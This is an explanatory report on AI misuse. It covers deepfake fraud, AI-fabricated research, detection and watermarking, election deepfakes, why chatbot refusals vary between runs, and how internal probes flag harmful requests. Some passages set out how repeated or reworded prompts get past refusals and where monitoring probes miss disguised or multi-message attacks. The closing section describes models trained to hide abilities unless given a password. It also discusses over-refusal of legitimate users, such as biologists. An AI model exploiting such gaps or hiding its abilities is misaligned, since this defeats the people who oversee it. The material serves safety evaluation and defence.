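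The $25 million theft mentioned earlier began in early 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in London and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but a video call in which the officer and several colleagues seemed to be present removed those doubts. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the deception only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had used existing footage to fake everyone else on the call. A call back to a known phone number would probably have exposed the fraud.

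The latest official loss figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims and included figures for AI for the first time in its report for 2025. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* puts AI-related losses at $893 million, from 22,364 complaints. That is about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

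The centre calculated AI's share by counting complaints that mentioned AI, without examining each recording or message to establish how the criminals had made it. This method misses people who didn't report the crime and victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic. The FBI says the figure may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats it as a minimum. But the method can also overcount, since victims may wrongly suspect AI, or may mention it because the scam offered shares in an imaginary AI company. The $893 million is a fair measure of losses that people associate with AI, but it doesn't measure how much AI increased those losses, and most of these types of fraud existed long before voice cloning.

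The total for each type of crime doesn't show how often criminals used AI either. The centre (IC3) attributes $3 billion of losses to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Arup's case is similar, but most such frauds need only a believable email, which criminals can write with or without AI.

### Fabricated research

A scientific fraudster can use AI to invent measurements, draw images of experiments that never took place, or write a paper based on the fake data or images. In 2023, Italian eye surgeons demonstrated in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4 could invent data for a trial comparing two corneal operations. The fake data showed that one operation was better, a conclusion that real trials don't support.

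Specialists who examined the data for *Nature* found signs of fabrication. Many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, an unusual number of ages ended in 7 or 8, and eyesight before surgery was unrelated to eyesight afterwards. These checks are useful, but someone who knew about them could ask a model for data that would pass. Editors have often responded to a suspicious paper by asking for the raw data, which AI makes much easier to fake.

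Generated images can also fool experts. Hartung and colleagues (2024) showed real and artificial pictures of tissue samples to more than 800 people. Experts did better than non-experts but could not identify the fakes reliably. Image checkers have traditionally caught fraud by finding the same picture used twice, which doesn't work if every picture is new.

Such demonstrations show what is possible, but how often it happens is much harder to establish. In a few published papers, AI use is certain. In 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* retracted an article that contained an absurd picture of a rat. Its authors had said they made the figures with the image generator Midjourney. Other papers contain phrases that a chatbot left behind, such as an offer to write "a possible introduction". A leftover phrase proves that a chatbot wrote the sentence, but not that anyone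 invented the results.

Larger estimates depend on inference. Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became common after ChatGPT appeared, and estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Many of those authors were probably just polishing their English. Suchak and colleagues (2025) found a surge in formulaic papers that used a public US health survey to link one factor to one disease, from about four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the surge involved AI and perhaps paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced articles.

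Those papers use real survey data, but their conclusions can still be false. If someone tests 100 pairs of factors and diseases that have no real link, about five will appear linked by chance at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. AI makes it easy to write up those five without reporting the other 95.

False papers do damage because other scientists build on them. Suppose three genuine trials with 100 patients each find that a drug has no effect, and an invented trial with 300 patients reports a 20-point improvement. A review that weights the trials by size will report a 10-point benefit, due entirely to the invented trial. Researchers at another laboratory may also spend months trying to reproduce the invented result. If they fail, they can't easily tell whether the original was fraudulent or mistaken, or whether they did something differently.

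Research fraud predates generative AI. The publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, most of them written before ChatGPT existed. AI makes such fraud easier, and journals still rely largely on unpaid reviewers who assume that authors are honest.

### Telling generated content from genuine content

A journal editor, a bank or a voter who wants to know where something came from has three kinds of tool.

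**Detectors** are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI content. For text, they look for features such as unusually predictable wording. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI's, which it withdrew in 2023, caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of exam essays by non-native English speakers, probably because the writers used simpler vocabulary. The best detectors are now much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that one commercial detector made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. The likelihood that a flagged document was written by AI also depends on how common AI text is among the documents checked.

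Detectors for images, sound and video perform worse on material that differs from their training examples. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people had circulated, openly available detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older academic tests. Chatbots are no substitute for these detectors, since most of those in the Brennan Center tests that Ahmed describes could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

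**Watermarks** are hidden patterns that a developer adds as the model generates content. In one method for text, software uses a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as favoured before each word, choosing a different half each time, and nudges the model towards the favoured words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count them. In ordinary text of *n* words, about half should be favoured by chance. If *f* words are favoured, this score measures how unusual the text is:

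z = (f − n/2) ÷ (√n / 2)

In a 200-word text with 140 favoured words, z is about 5.7. Ordinary writing would score that high less than once in ten million tries. If someone rewrites half of the text, the untouched half still has about 70 favoured words, but the rewritten half has only about 50, and z falls to 2.8. Ordinary writing scores that high about once in 350 tries. A university that checks thousands of essays would need a stricter limit to avoid false accusations, and at a limit of 4 it would miss this half-rewritten text.

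Watermarks in images and audio can survive some cropping and compression. But every watermark depends on the developer adding it, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person made the content.

**Signed records of origin** help verify genuine material instead of identifying fakes. The main standard, C2PA, lets a camera or editing program attach a digital signature and a record of how it made or changed a file. The signature depends on a secret code in the device and on the file's exact contents, so it no longer matches if someone later alters the file.

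The signatures are very hard to forge, so most failures happen elsewhere. A screenshot has no record, and many websites remove the record when someone uploads a picture. A valid signature shows only which device signed the file, and a camera will sign a photograph of a screen. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that it had not originally captured. There is no single error rate for such a system. Its usefulness depends mostly on how many cameras, programs and websites keep the records intact.

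People can exploit this uncertainty by calling genuine evidence fake, a tactic legal scholars named the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated, although thousands of people attended. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that politicians gained support by dismissing a true scandal as misinformation when the evidence was written, but generally not when it was on video. Realistic fake video could make such denials more effective against real video. Experts interviewed for *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worried that voters would begin to doubt real content as well as fall for fakes.

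### Whether the early warnings were exaggerated

Before the 2024 elections, many experts expected deepfakes to mislead voters on a large scale. Sixteen US states passed laws on AI in campaigns, according to a PolitiFact article on why the feared disaster did not happen. A Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of 78 election deepfakes from that period found no intent to deceive in half of them. In one case, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. According to the analysis, people could have made most of the deceptive examples cheaply without AI. On this view, the number of people willing to believe and share political misinformation limits it, and cheaper production does little to change that number.

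KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which viewers found deepfakes at least as credible as real videos and were equally swayed by them. The results suggest that people can't rely on their own eyes to spot a fake, but also that a campaign that already has damaging real footage of its opponent would gain little from one.

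Those who still expect serious harm reply that 2024 was too early for a fair test. Campaigns spent almost nothing on AI ads that year, and the chatbots that beat champion debaters came later. They also point out that lists of known deepfakes may miss successful deceptions, but this doesn't show that there are many such deceptions.

So far, the sceptics have the stronger case on elections. AI advertising increased enormously in 2026, but nobody has shown that it changed a result, and the strongest form of AI persuasion requires voters to take part in a long conversation. Their reasoning doesn't apply to fraud. A political fake has to persuade thousands of people, many of whom already have firm opinions and hear from the other side, while the people who defrauded Arup had to deceive one employee for long enough to get 15 transfers made.

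## Why the same request can be refused once and answered the next time

Someone who sends a chatbot the same harmful request twice may get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. Often this happens because the software picks each word partly at random. The calculation can also come out slightly differently when the server is busy, or the developer may have changed the model between the two attempts. Sometimes the two replies are much alike, but the program or person grading them labels one a refusal and the other an answer. Testers need to separate these causes to tell whether a new safeguard worked.

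### Random choice and temperature

Temperature is the setting that controls how random each word choice is. Before drawing a word, the software raises each possible word's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a reply to a harmful request can open only with "I can't" (probability 0.95) or "Sure" (0.05). At a temperature of 1, the software picks "Sure" one time in 20. At 0.5, it squares both probabilities, giving 0.9025 and 0.0025, and divides each by their sum, so the chance of "Sure" falls to 0.0025 ÷ 0.905, or about 0.3 per cent. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable word, so "Sure" never appears.

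One word can strongly affect the rest of a reply because the model calculates every later word from the text so far. A reply that opens with "Sure" will usually go on to help. The software picks words using a random-number generator that starts from a number called the seed, so it makes the same picks when the seed and the probabilities are the same.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often chance changes a refusal by giving 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four small open-weight models. Each model answered every request under 20 settings (four temperatures, with five seeds at each), which produced 70,080 answers. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The study counted a request as changing label if its answers did not all get the same label.

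| Model | Changed label at temperature 0 (5 answers) | Changed label at temperature 1 (5 answers) | Changed label across all 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The range of 18 to 28 per cent in the last column is a generous count, since it includes requests that drew 19 refusals and one hedged reply. A stricter measure, which counts a request as unstable only if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label, gives 7 to 12 per cent. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen treated partial help as refusal, the average across the four models fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. So on about one request in nine, a model fully complied at least once but not every time.

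Copyright requests accounted for much of the instability. They made up 112 of the 876 requests, and 89 per cent of them were unstable by the stricter measure, compared with 22 per cent of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so these groups are rough. But the models' answers varied most where the rule was least clear, and whether to reproduce a copyrighted passage is much less clear than whether to encourage self-harm. The overall figures therefore probably overstate how inconsistent the models are on the most dangerous requests.

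Larsen also estimated how many tries an attacker would need. In 454 combinations of model and request, about 13 per cent of the total, the model fully complied at least once. Among these, the median expected number of tries was two, and 69 per cent would yield full compliance within five.

A tester who sends a request only once can get an unrepresentative answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority label across all 20 answers for 92.5 per cent of requests, and using three answers raised this to 95.1 per cent. At temperature 0 the figure for one answer was 98.7 per cent, but many products run at higher temperatures, and testing only at 0 overstates how reliable a single answer from them is.

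### Whether larger models are steadier

The models in Larsen's study had at most 12 billion weights, and none was a leading model. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o and three open-weight models. With three answers per prompt at temperature 0, about 82 per cent of model-prompt pairs showed no failure. When Broadwater collected up to 100 answers per prompt, prompts that had looked safe sometimes produced failures, and models with similar scores on the short test differed in failure rate by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated rate settled only after 20 to 50 answers. Broadwater counted incoherent text as well as harmful help as failures, so the rates don't directly measure danger.

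The newest evidence, *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of mistake, in which an AI agent completes an ordinary task in a harmful way. It tested agents on 110 office tasks where this could happen, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's resignation without revealing the resignation on a shared calendar. Each agent tried every task five times.

| Model | Tasks with no unsafe action in any of five attempts |
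|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro acted safely at least once on 51.8 per cent of tasks, but on more than 40 per cent of all tasks it acted safely in some attempts and not in others. Gemini 3.8 Flash acted safely at least once on only 46.4 per cent of tasks, fewer than DeepSeek, but it acted safely in every attempt on more tasks than DeepSeek did.

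These results are not refusal rates. The users in the test meant no harm, and Li and colleagues deliberately kept tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had usually failed. Leading models may well be more consistent when a request is plainly dangerous. Still, the results make it hard to argue that only small models are inconsistent.

### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

Larsen's labels changed even at temperature 0, where the software makes no random choice. Part of the reason is that computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Imagine a machine that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

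- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first step gives 1,004, which the machine rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,004 again, so the total is **1,000**.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first step gives exactly 8. Adding it to 1,000 gives 1,008, which the machine rounds to **1,010**.

Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up enormous quantities of numbers for every word. When the two best candidates for the next word are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can put the other one ahead. The model then continues from a different text, so the two answers can end up very different.

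*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this variation to how servers group requests. Engineers often blamed it on parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. According to the post, a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on how many requests there are, so the same request can give different results in batches of different sizes. Running exactly the same batch again would give exactly the same result, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so the variation looks random to them.

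The company asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments. Then 992 said the physicist was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

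The fix slows models down. In a separate test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a later version, for a widely used open-source serving program, that was about 34 per cent slower than normal on average. This version also lets users set a seed for each request, so answers can be repeated even above temperature 0. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility because of the slowdown.

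Rounding can also turn a refusal into an answer, which matters more than a different wording of Feynman's birthplace. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that this happens, but rarely. In tests of three very small models, automatic scoring suggested that changing the batch altered 0.51 per cent of safety results. Kadadekar then read 63 of the suspected changes and judged only 17 to be real, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16 per cent. Most of the others were refusals in different words.

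In an extension to 15 models, rates ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent, with 159 changes from answering to refusing and 81 the other way. Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had earlier changed label. Of these, 22 changed again with the standard software and none did with the batch-proof calculations. So rounding causes some reversals, but in most tests it will matter far less than temperature.

### Models that change under the same name

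Even a perfectly repeatable server can answer the same request differently once the system behind it changes. Developers retrain models, rewrite hidden instructions, adjust filters and redirect requests to other models, often without changing the public name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change silent unless the company discloses it and links it to a named version and date.

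All nine AI providers examined offered dated or numbered versions, so a tester can request a particular one. But providers also offer general names that point to whichever version is current, and only two of the nine published a list of what each name currently meant. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Setting the temperature to 0 does not protect against such changes, because temperature controls how the software picks words, not which model it runs.

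Even with a dated version, an outsider has to trust the provider about which model is running. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the published safety tests. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each one by a fingerprint computed from its contents, so a tester can check later that the model has not changed.

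Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, seem to have found a large change of this kind while studying how chatbots treat users who sound delusional, which is more a question of error than misuse. In early October 2025 they tested the version of ChatGPT-5 that OpenAI offers to developers, and compared the results with another project's mid-August tests under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and feeding delusions outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same dates, so differences in how the two teams ran the tests probably don't explain the reversal. The comparison rests on only 14 conversations per model, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce so complete a reversal.

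The study also found that a model can behave differently on the same day depending on how people reach it. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the connection developers use, as in the ordinary chat window. Most researchers test through the API, while most of the public uses the chat window.

Smaller differences are much harder to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a misbehaviour rate that rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent after an update. With 1,000 questions per test, that is a rise from four bad answers to nine. If the model had not changed and its true rate was between those two figures, two tests would still differ by at least that much about one time in five.

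Kaplan therefore recommends comparing the unchanged model with itself first, to see how much difference is just noise. Very few earlier studies did anything similar. One exception, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, reported large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. It also gave the rates at which an unchanged version's answers differed, 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. In Kaplan's own tests of two small models, most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI grader, so asking more questions was a better use of money than finding a better grader.

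Changing a model's settings can affect its behaviour as much as updating it. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A business that turns reasoning off to save money may therefore get behaviour that never appeared in safety tests.

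### How the grader changes the result

Each answer has to be classified as a refusal or not. The simplest method is a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't", but it can count too many unsafe answers or too few. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test of 50 harmful requests, each asked 100 times with no attempt to disguise it. The keyword search counted all 50 requests as successful at least once. But some of the answers were incoherent text that contained no refusal phrase, and when the author read them, only about 42 per cent of the requests had succeeded. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), by contrast, a keyword program missed most of the unsafe answers.

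Researchers now mostly use another language model as the grader. In Larsen's study, two AI graders labelled the same 35,005 answers from two of the models and agreed on 89.1 per cent of them. That figure flatters them, because both called most answers refusals and would often have agreed by accident. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

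Given how often each grader used each label, chance alone would produce about 71.2 per cent agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.891 − 0.712) ÷ (1 − 0.712), or 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Disagreement was worst on the most important label, full compliance. Of the 2,915 answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled as full compliance, the other grader, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled 940 as refusals.

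Haiku's own labels were also sometimes inconsistent. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text under all five seeds for 154 requests, but Haiku gave mixed labels to nine of them. For the two models with both sets of labels, Larsen recalculated the results using only answers on which the graders agreed. The share of requests that changed label fell from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent, so grader disagreement can't explain the whole finding. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of borderline answers that really did vary.

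How closely AI graders agree depends heavily on the subject of the request and on what they are judging. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models grade the same answers and measured their agreement with a statistic similar to kappa, on which 0 again means chance. For requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, agreement was 0.90 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.60 on whether it was safe. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, agreement on safety was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, although the graders gave the same label about 74 per cent of the time. Most of the graders labelled nearly everything safe, while one labelled most of it unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice at all. Repeating the test will not resolve this disagreement,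 because the graders applied different definitions of "safe".

Comparisons with human graders are just as mixed. On 185 answers in *Single Canonical Prompts*, an AI grader and a person had a kappa of 0.91 on refusals and 0.86 on unsafe help. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many AI graders did little better than random guessing on some models' answers to deliberate attacks. Those answers can look quite unlike the ones the graders learned from. Human graders are an imperfect standard too, since the two research assistants in each of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations agreed only moderately with each other, and each agreed more with the AI grader.

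Grading errors distort results most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and a grader catches 90 per cent of the harmful answers but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The grader will flag 90 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones. The reported failure rate will be 2.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and fewer than a third of the flagged answers will be real failures. Kadadekar's hand check found a similar share, with 17 real changes among 63.

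Some apparent refusals are technical failures. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude randomly refused 42 per cent of the time. The author later withdrew the figure because the analysis had counted overloaded servers' failures to answer as refusals.

### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

An attacker who gets a refusal can simply ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is:

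1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. A company that suspends accounts after a run of refusals can stop an attacker well before the hundredth attempt, although the GAO's testers, who had hours to try, also got past suspensions.

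An average of 1 per cent can also mean something quite different. Perhaps one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do. A safety test that asks each request once would report 1 per cent in either case, but the attacker's prospects are not the same:

| Attempts at one randomly chosen request | If every request succeeds 1% of the time | If one request in 100 always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
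| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

In the right-hand column, repeating a request is useless, so the attacker does better to try different ones. Someone who tries 100 different requests has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in both cases. Limiting retries helps if every request occasionally succeeds, but if a few requests always succeed, the developer needs to find and fix those. The developer can only tell which problem they have by testing each request repeatedly.

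The evidence suggests that real models are somewhere in between. Larsen and Broadwater both found failures concentrated in a minority of requests, many of which caused a failure only some of the time. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of AI agents on long tasks, reports that the share of scenarios with at least one unsafe result rose with more runs for every model. Many of these scenarios failed within the first few runs, while a smaller number failed only rarely.

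Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model answers 1 per cent of harmful requests and the trials are independent, the chance that it refuses 300 in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Across a million similar requests, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 harmful answers. To rule out a rate above one in a million by testing alone, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure, and a grader that almost never made a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble what attackers will ask, because three hundred refusals of one request are very little evidence that the model would refuse a different one.

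### What identical answers would and would not fix

If investigators could reproduce a chatbot's answers exactly, they could replay a conversation in which it helped someone plan an attack and confirm that the record was accurate. They could then change one thing, such as a filter or a hidden instruction, and know that any difference in the answer came from that change. Researchers studying why the model complied could examine the activations behind the actual harmful answer rather than a near copy. This requires the developer to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, and the random seed.

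But a consistent model is not necessarily safe, because it can give the same dangerous answer every time. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because labels change least there, yet the four models fully complied least often, 3.0 per cent of the time, at the highest temperature. Larsen suspects that some of the high-temperature answers were too incoherent to help anyone.

If a model always gave the same answer to the same text, an attacker would gain nothing by resending a refused prompt, but could get round this by changing a few words. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each refused more than 94 per cent of reworded versions of prompts designed to draw a refusal, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that got through. If answers were fixed, anyone who found such a rewording could share it, and it would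 work every time for everyone using the same version and settings. The developer could reproduce the failure just as easily and confirm that a fix worked on that wording, but would still have to test many others.

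## What a model's internals can and cannot reveal about misuse

Nobody can test every wording of a harmful request, so researchers also study the calculations inside the model. For misuse, they mostly want to know whether a request is harmful, whether the model contains dangerous knowledge, and whether its safeguards will work on untested requests. Developers already use internal signals to flag harmful requests in their products. Determining what knowledge a model contains is much harder, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a model's internals how it will respond to new requests.

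### How a probe scores a request

For each word or word fragment, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. A linear probe turns this list into one score:

1. The software copies the activation vector as the model processes the text.
2. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant.
3. It converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
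4. If the score is above a chosen threshold, it raises an alert.

If **x** is the activation vector, **w** the weights and *b* the constant, the score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(**w**·**x** + *b*)</sup>)

Suppose the vector has only three numbers, 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 2, and the constant is −2. The total is 0.8 − 0.1 + 3 − 2 = 1.7, which gives a score of about 0.85. The probe raises an alert if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

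Developers train a probe on a model's internals by running the model on conversations labelled harmful or harmless and adjusting the probe's weights until the harmful ones score high. This process doesn't ensure that the probe responds to the reason a request is dangerous, so it may learn to detect an alarming tone instead.

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment. Running even a small separate language model as a classifier takes about 8 billion.

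### What probes catch in real products

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use a probe as the first check in their system for detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during each exchange and produces a score. If the score is high enough, the software sends the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two scores. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design in which one classifier checked everything.

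Live traffic can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the system missed, so Anthropic also invited people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. No attack worked on all eight. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a probe working alone missed roughly 1.4 per cent of attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of ordinary conversations. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

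Combining the two detectors worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. This is somewhat reassuring for stacked safeguards, which add little when they all fail on the same requests.

In cybersecurity, an attacker's question can look almost identical to a defender's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), compares several probes with language models prompted to spot attacks in this domain. The results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products.

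| Test | Simple linear probe | Probe the team selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on short, legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
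| Attacks that an AI had disguised missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over the whole text. If a 100-word attack scores 10 on each word and the surrounding 900,000 words score 0, the average is about 0.001. The selected probe scores about ten word fragments at a time and uses the highest score, so the surrounding text can't lower the result.

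The selected probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. When the team passed the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors overall than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. The probe's weakness against disguised attacks is more worrying, because determined attackers will use them.

A probe from Reflection AI did much better on its own test. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in recordings of AI agents at work, compared with 72.7 per cent for a separate language model reading the text. The probe slowed the system's output by only 0.6 per cent, though it needed an extra processor. But the researchers set its threshold to allow false alarms on up to 5 per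 cent of a set of difficult harmless recordings, and a product that interrupted 5 per cent of its ordinary users would be unpopular. The test also used different material from Google's, so the results don't show which probe is better.

### Why most alerts can be false

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, the results would be roughly:

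| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious requests | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | 10,000 | 9,989,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,095 alerts (0.94 per cent) are real. If the company suspended a different user for each alert, it would suspend about 105 innocent people for every attacker.

A second check makes alerts much more reliable. If it confirms 95 per cent of the real alerts and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. This is why Anthropic and Google both pair a probe with a classifier that needs more computing power. Alerts are also more reliable when the people being checked are already under suspicion. Among accounts where one request in 100 is malicious, about 91 per cent of the original detector's alerts would be right.

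Nobody knows the true share of malicious requests, but if it were one in 100,000, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected would raise about 770 alerts for each real attack it caught, assuming the rates for short prompts in the table. Anthropic's system would refuse about 5,000 of the 10 million requests, and at least 98 per cent of those refusals would be mistakes, because only 100 of the requests would be malicious. Few users would notice a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000. The mistakes would mainly affect people such as biologists, whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

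### When intent leaves no trace

A user's intent may appear nowhere in the activations, so even a better probe can't always separate misuse from legitimate use. Apart from small rounding differences, the activations depend only on the model's weights and the text it processes. If a security tester and a thief have identical conversations with the same model, the activations are the same, so any probe will give both people the same score.

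A probe can detect only what the text suggests about its purpose. In their training data, Alfano and colleagues treated developing a software patch as always harmless, stealing passwords as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only if the purpose was malicious. An AI judge then labelled the passages, and the researchers left a passage unlabelled if the judge did not give a consistent verdict. The 93.1 per cent detection rate therefore excludes many of the cases where intent is hardest to judge.

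To distinguish a security tester from a thief, a company needs information from outside the conversation, such as the account's history or proof of where the user works. A probe of the model's internals can help the company decide which users to ask for that proof.

### Whether a model lacks knowledge or withholds it

When a model gives no useful answer about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, it may have it but refuse to answer, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. The model may even have learned to answer badly on purpose. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password the models appeared to lack the ability, but further training on a few good examples often restored it.

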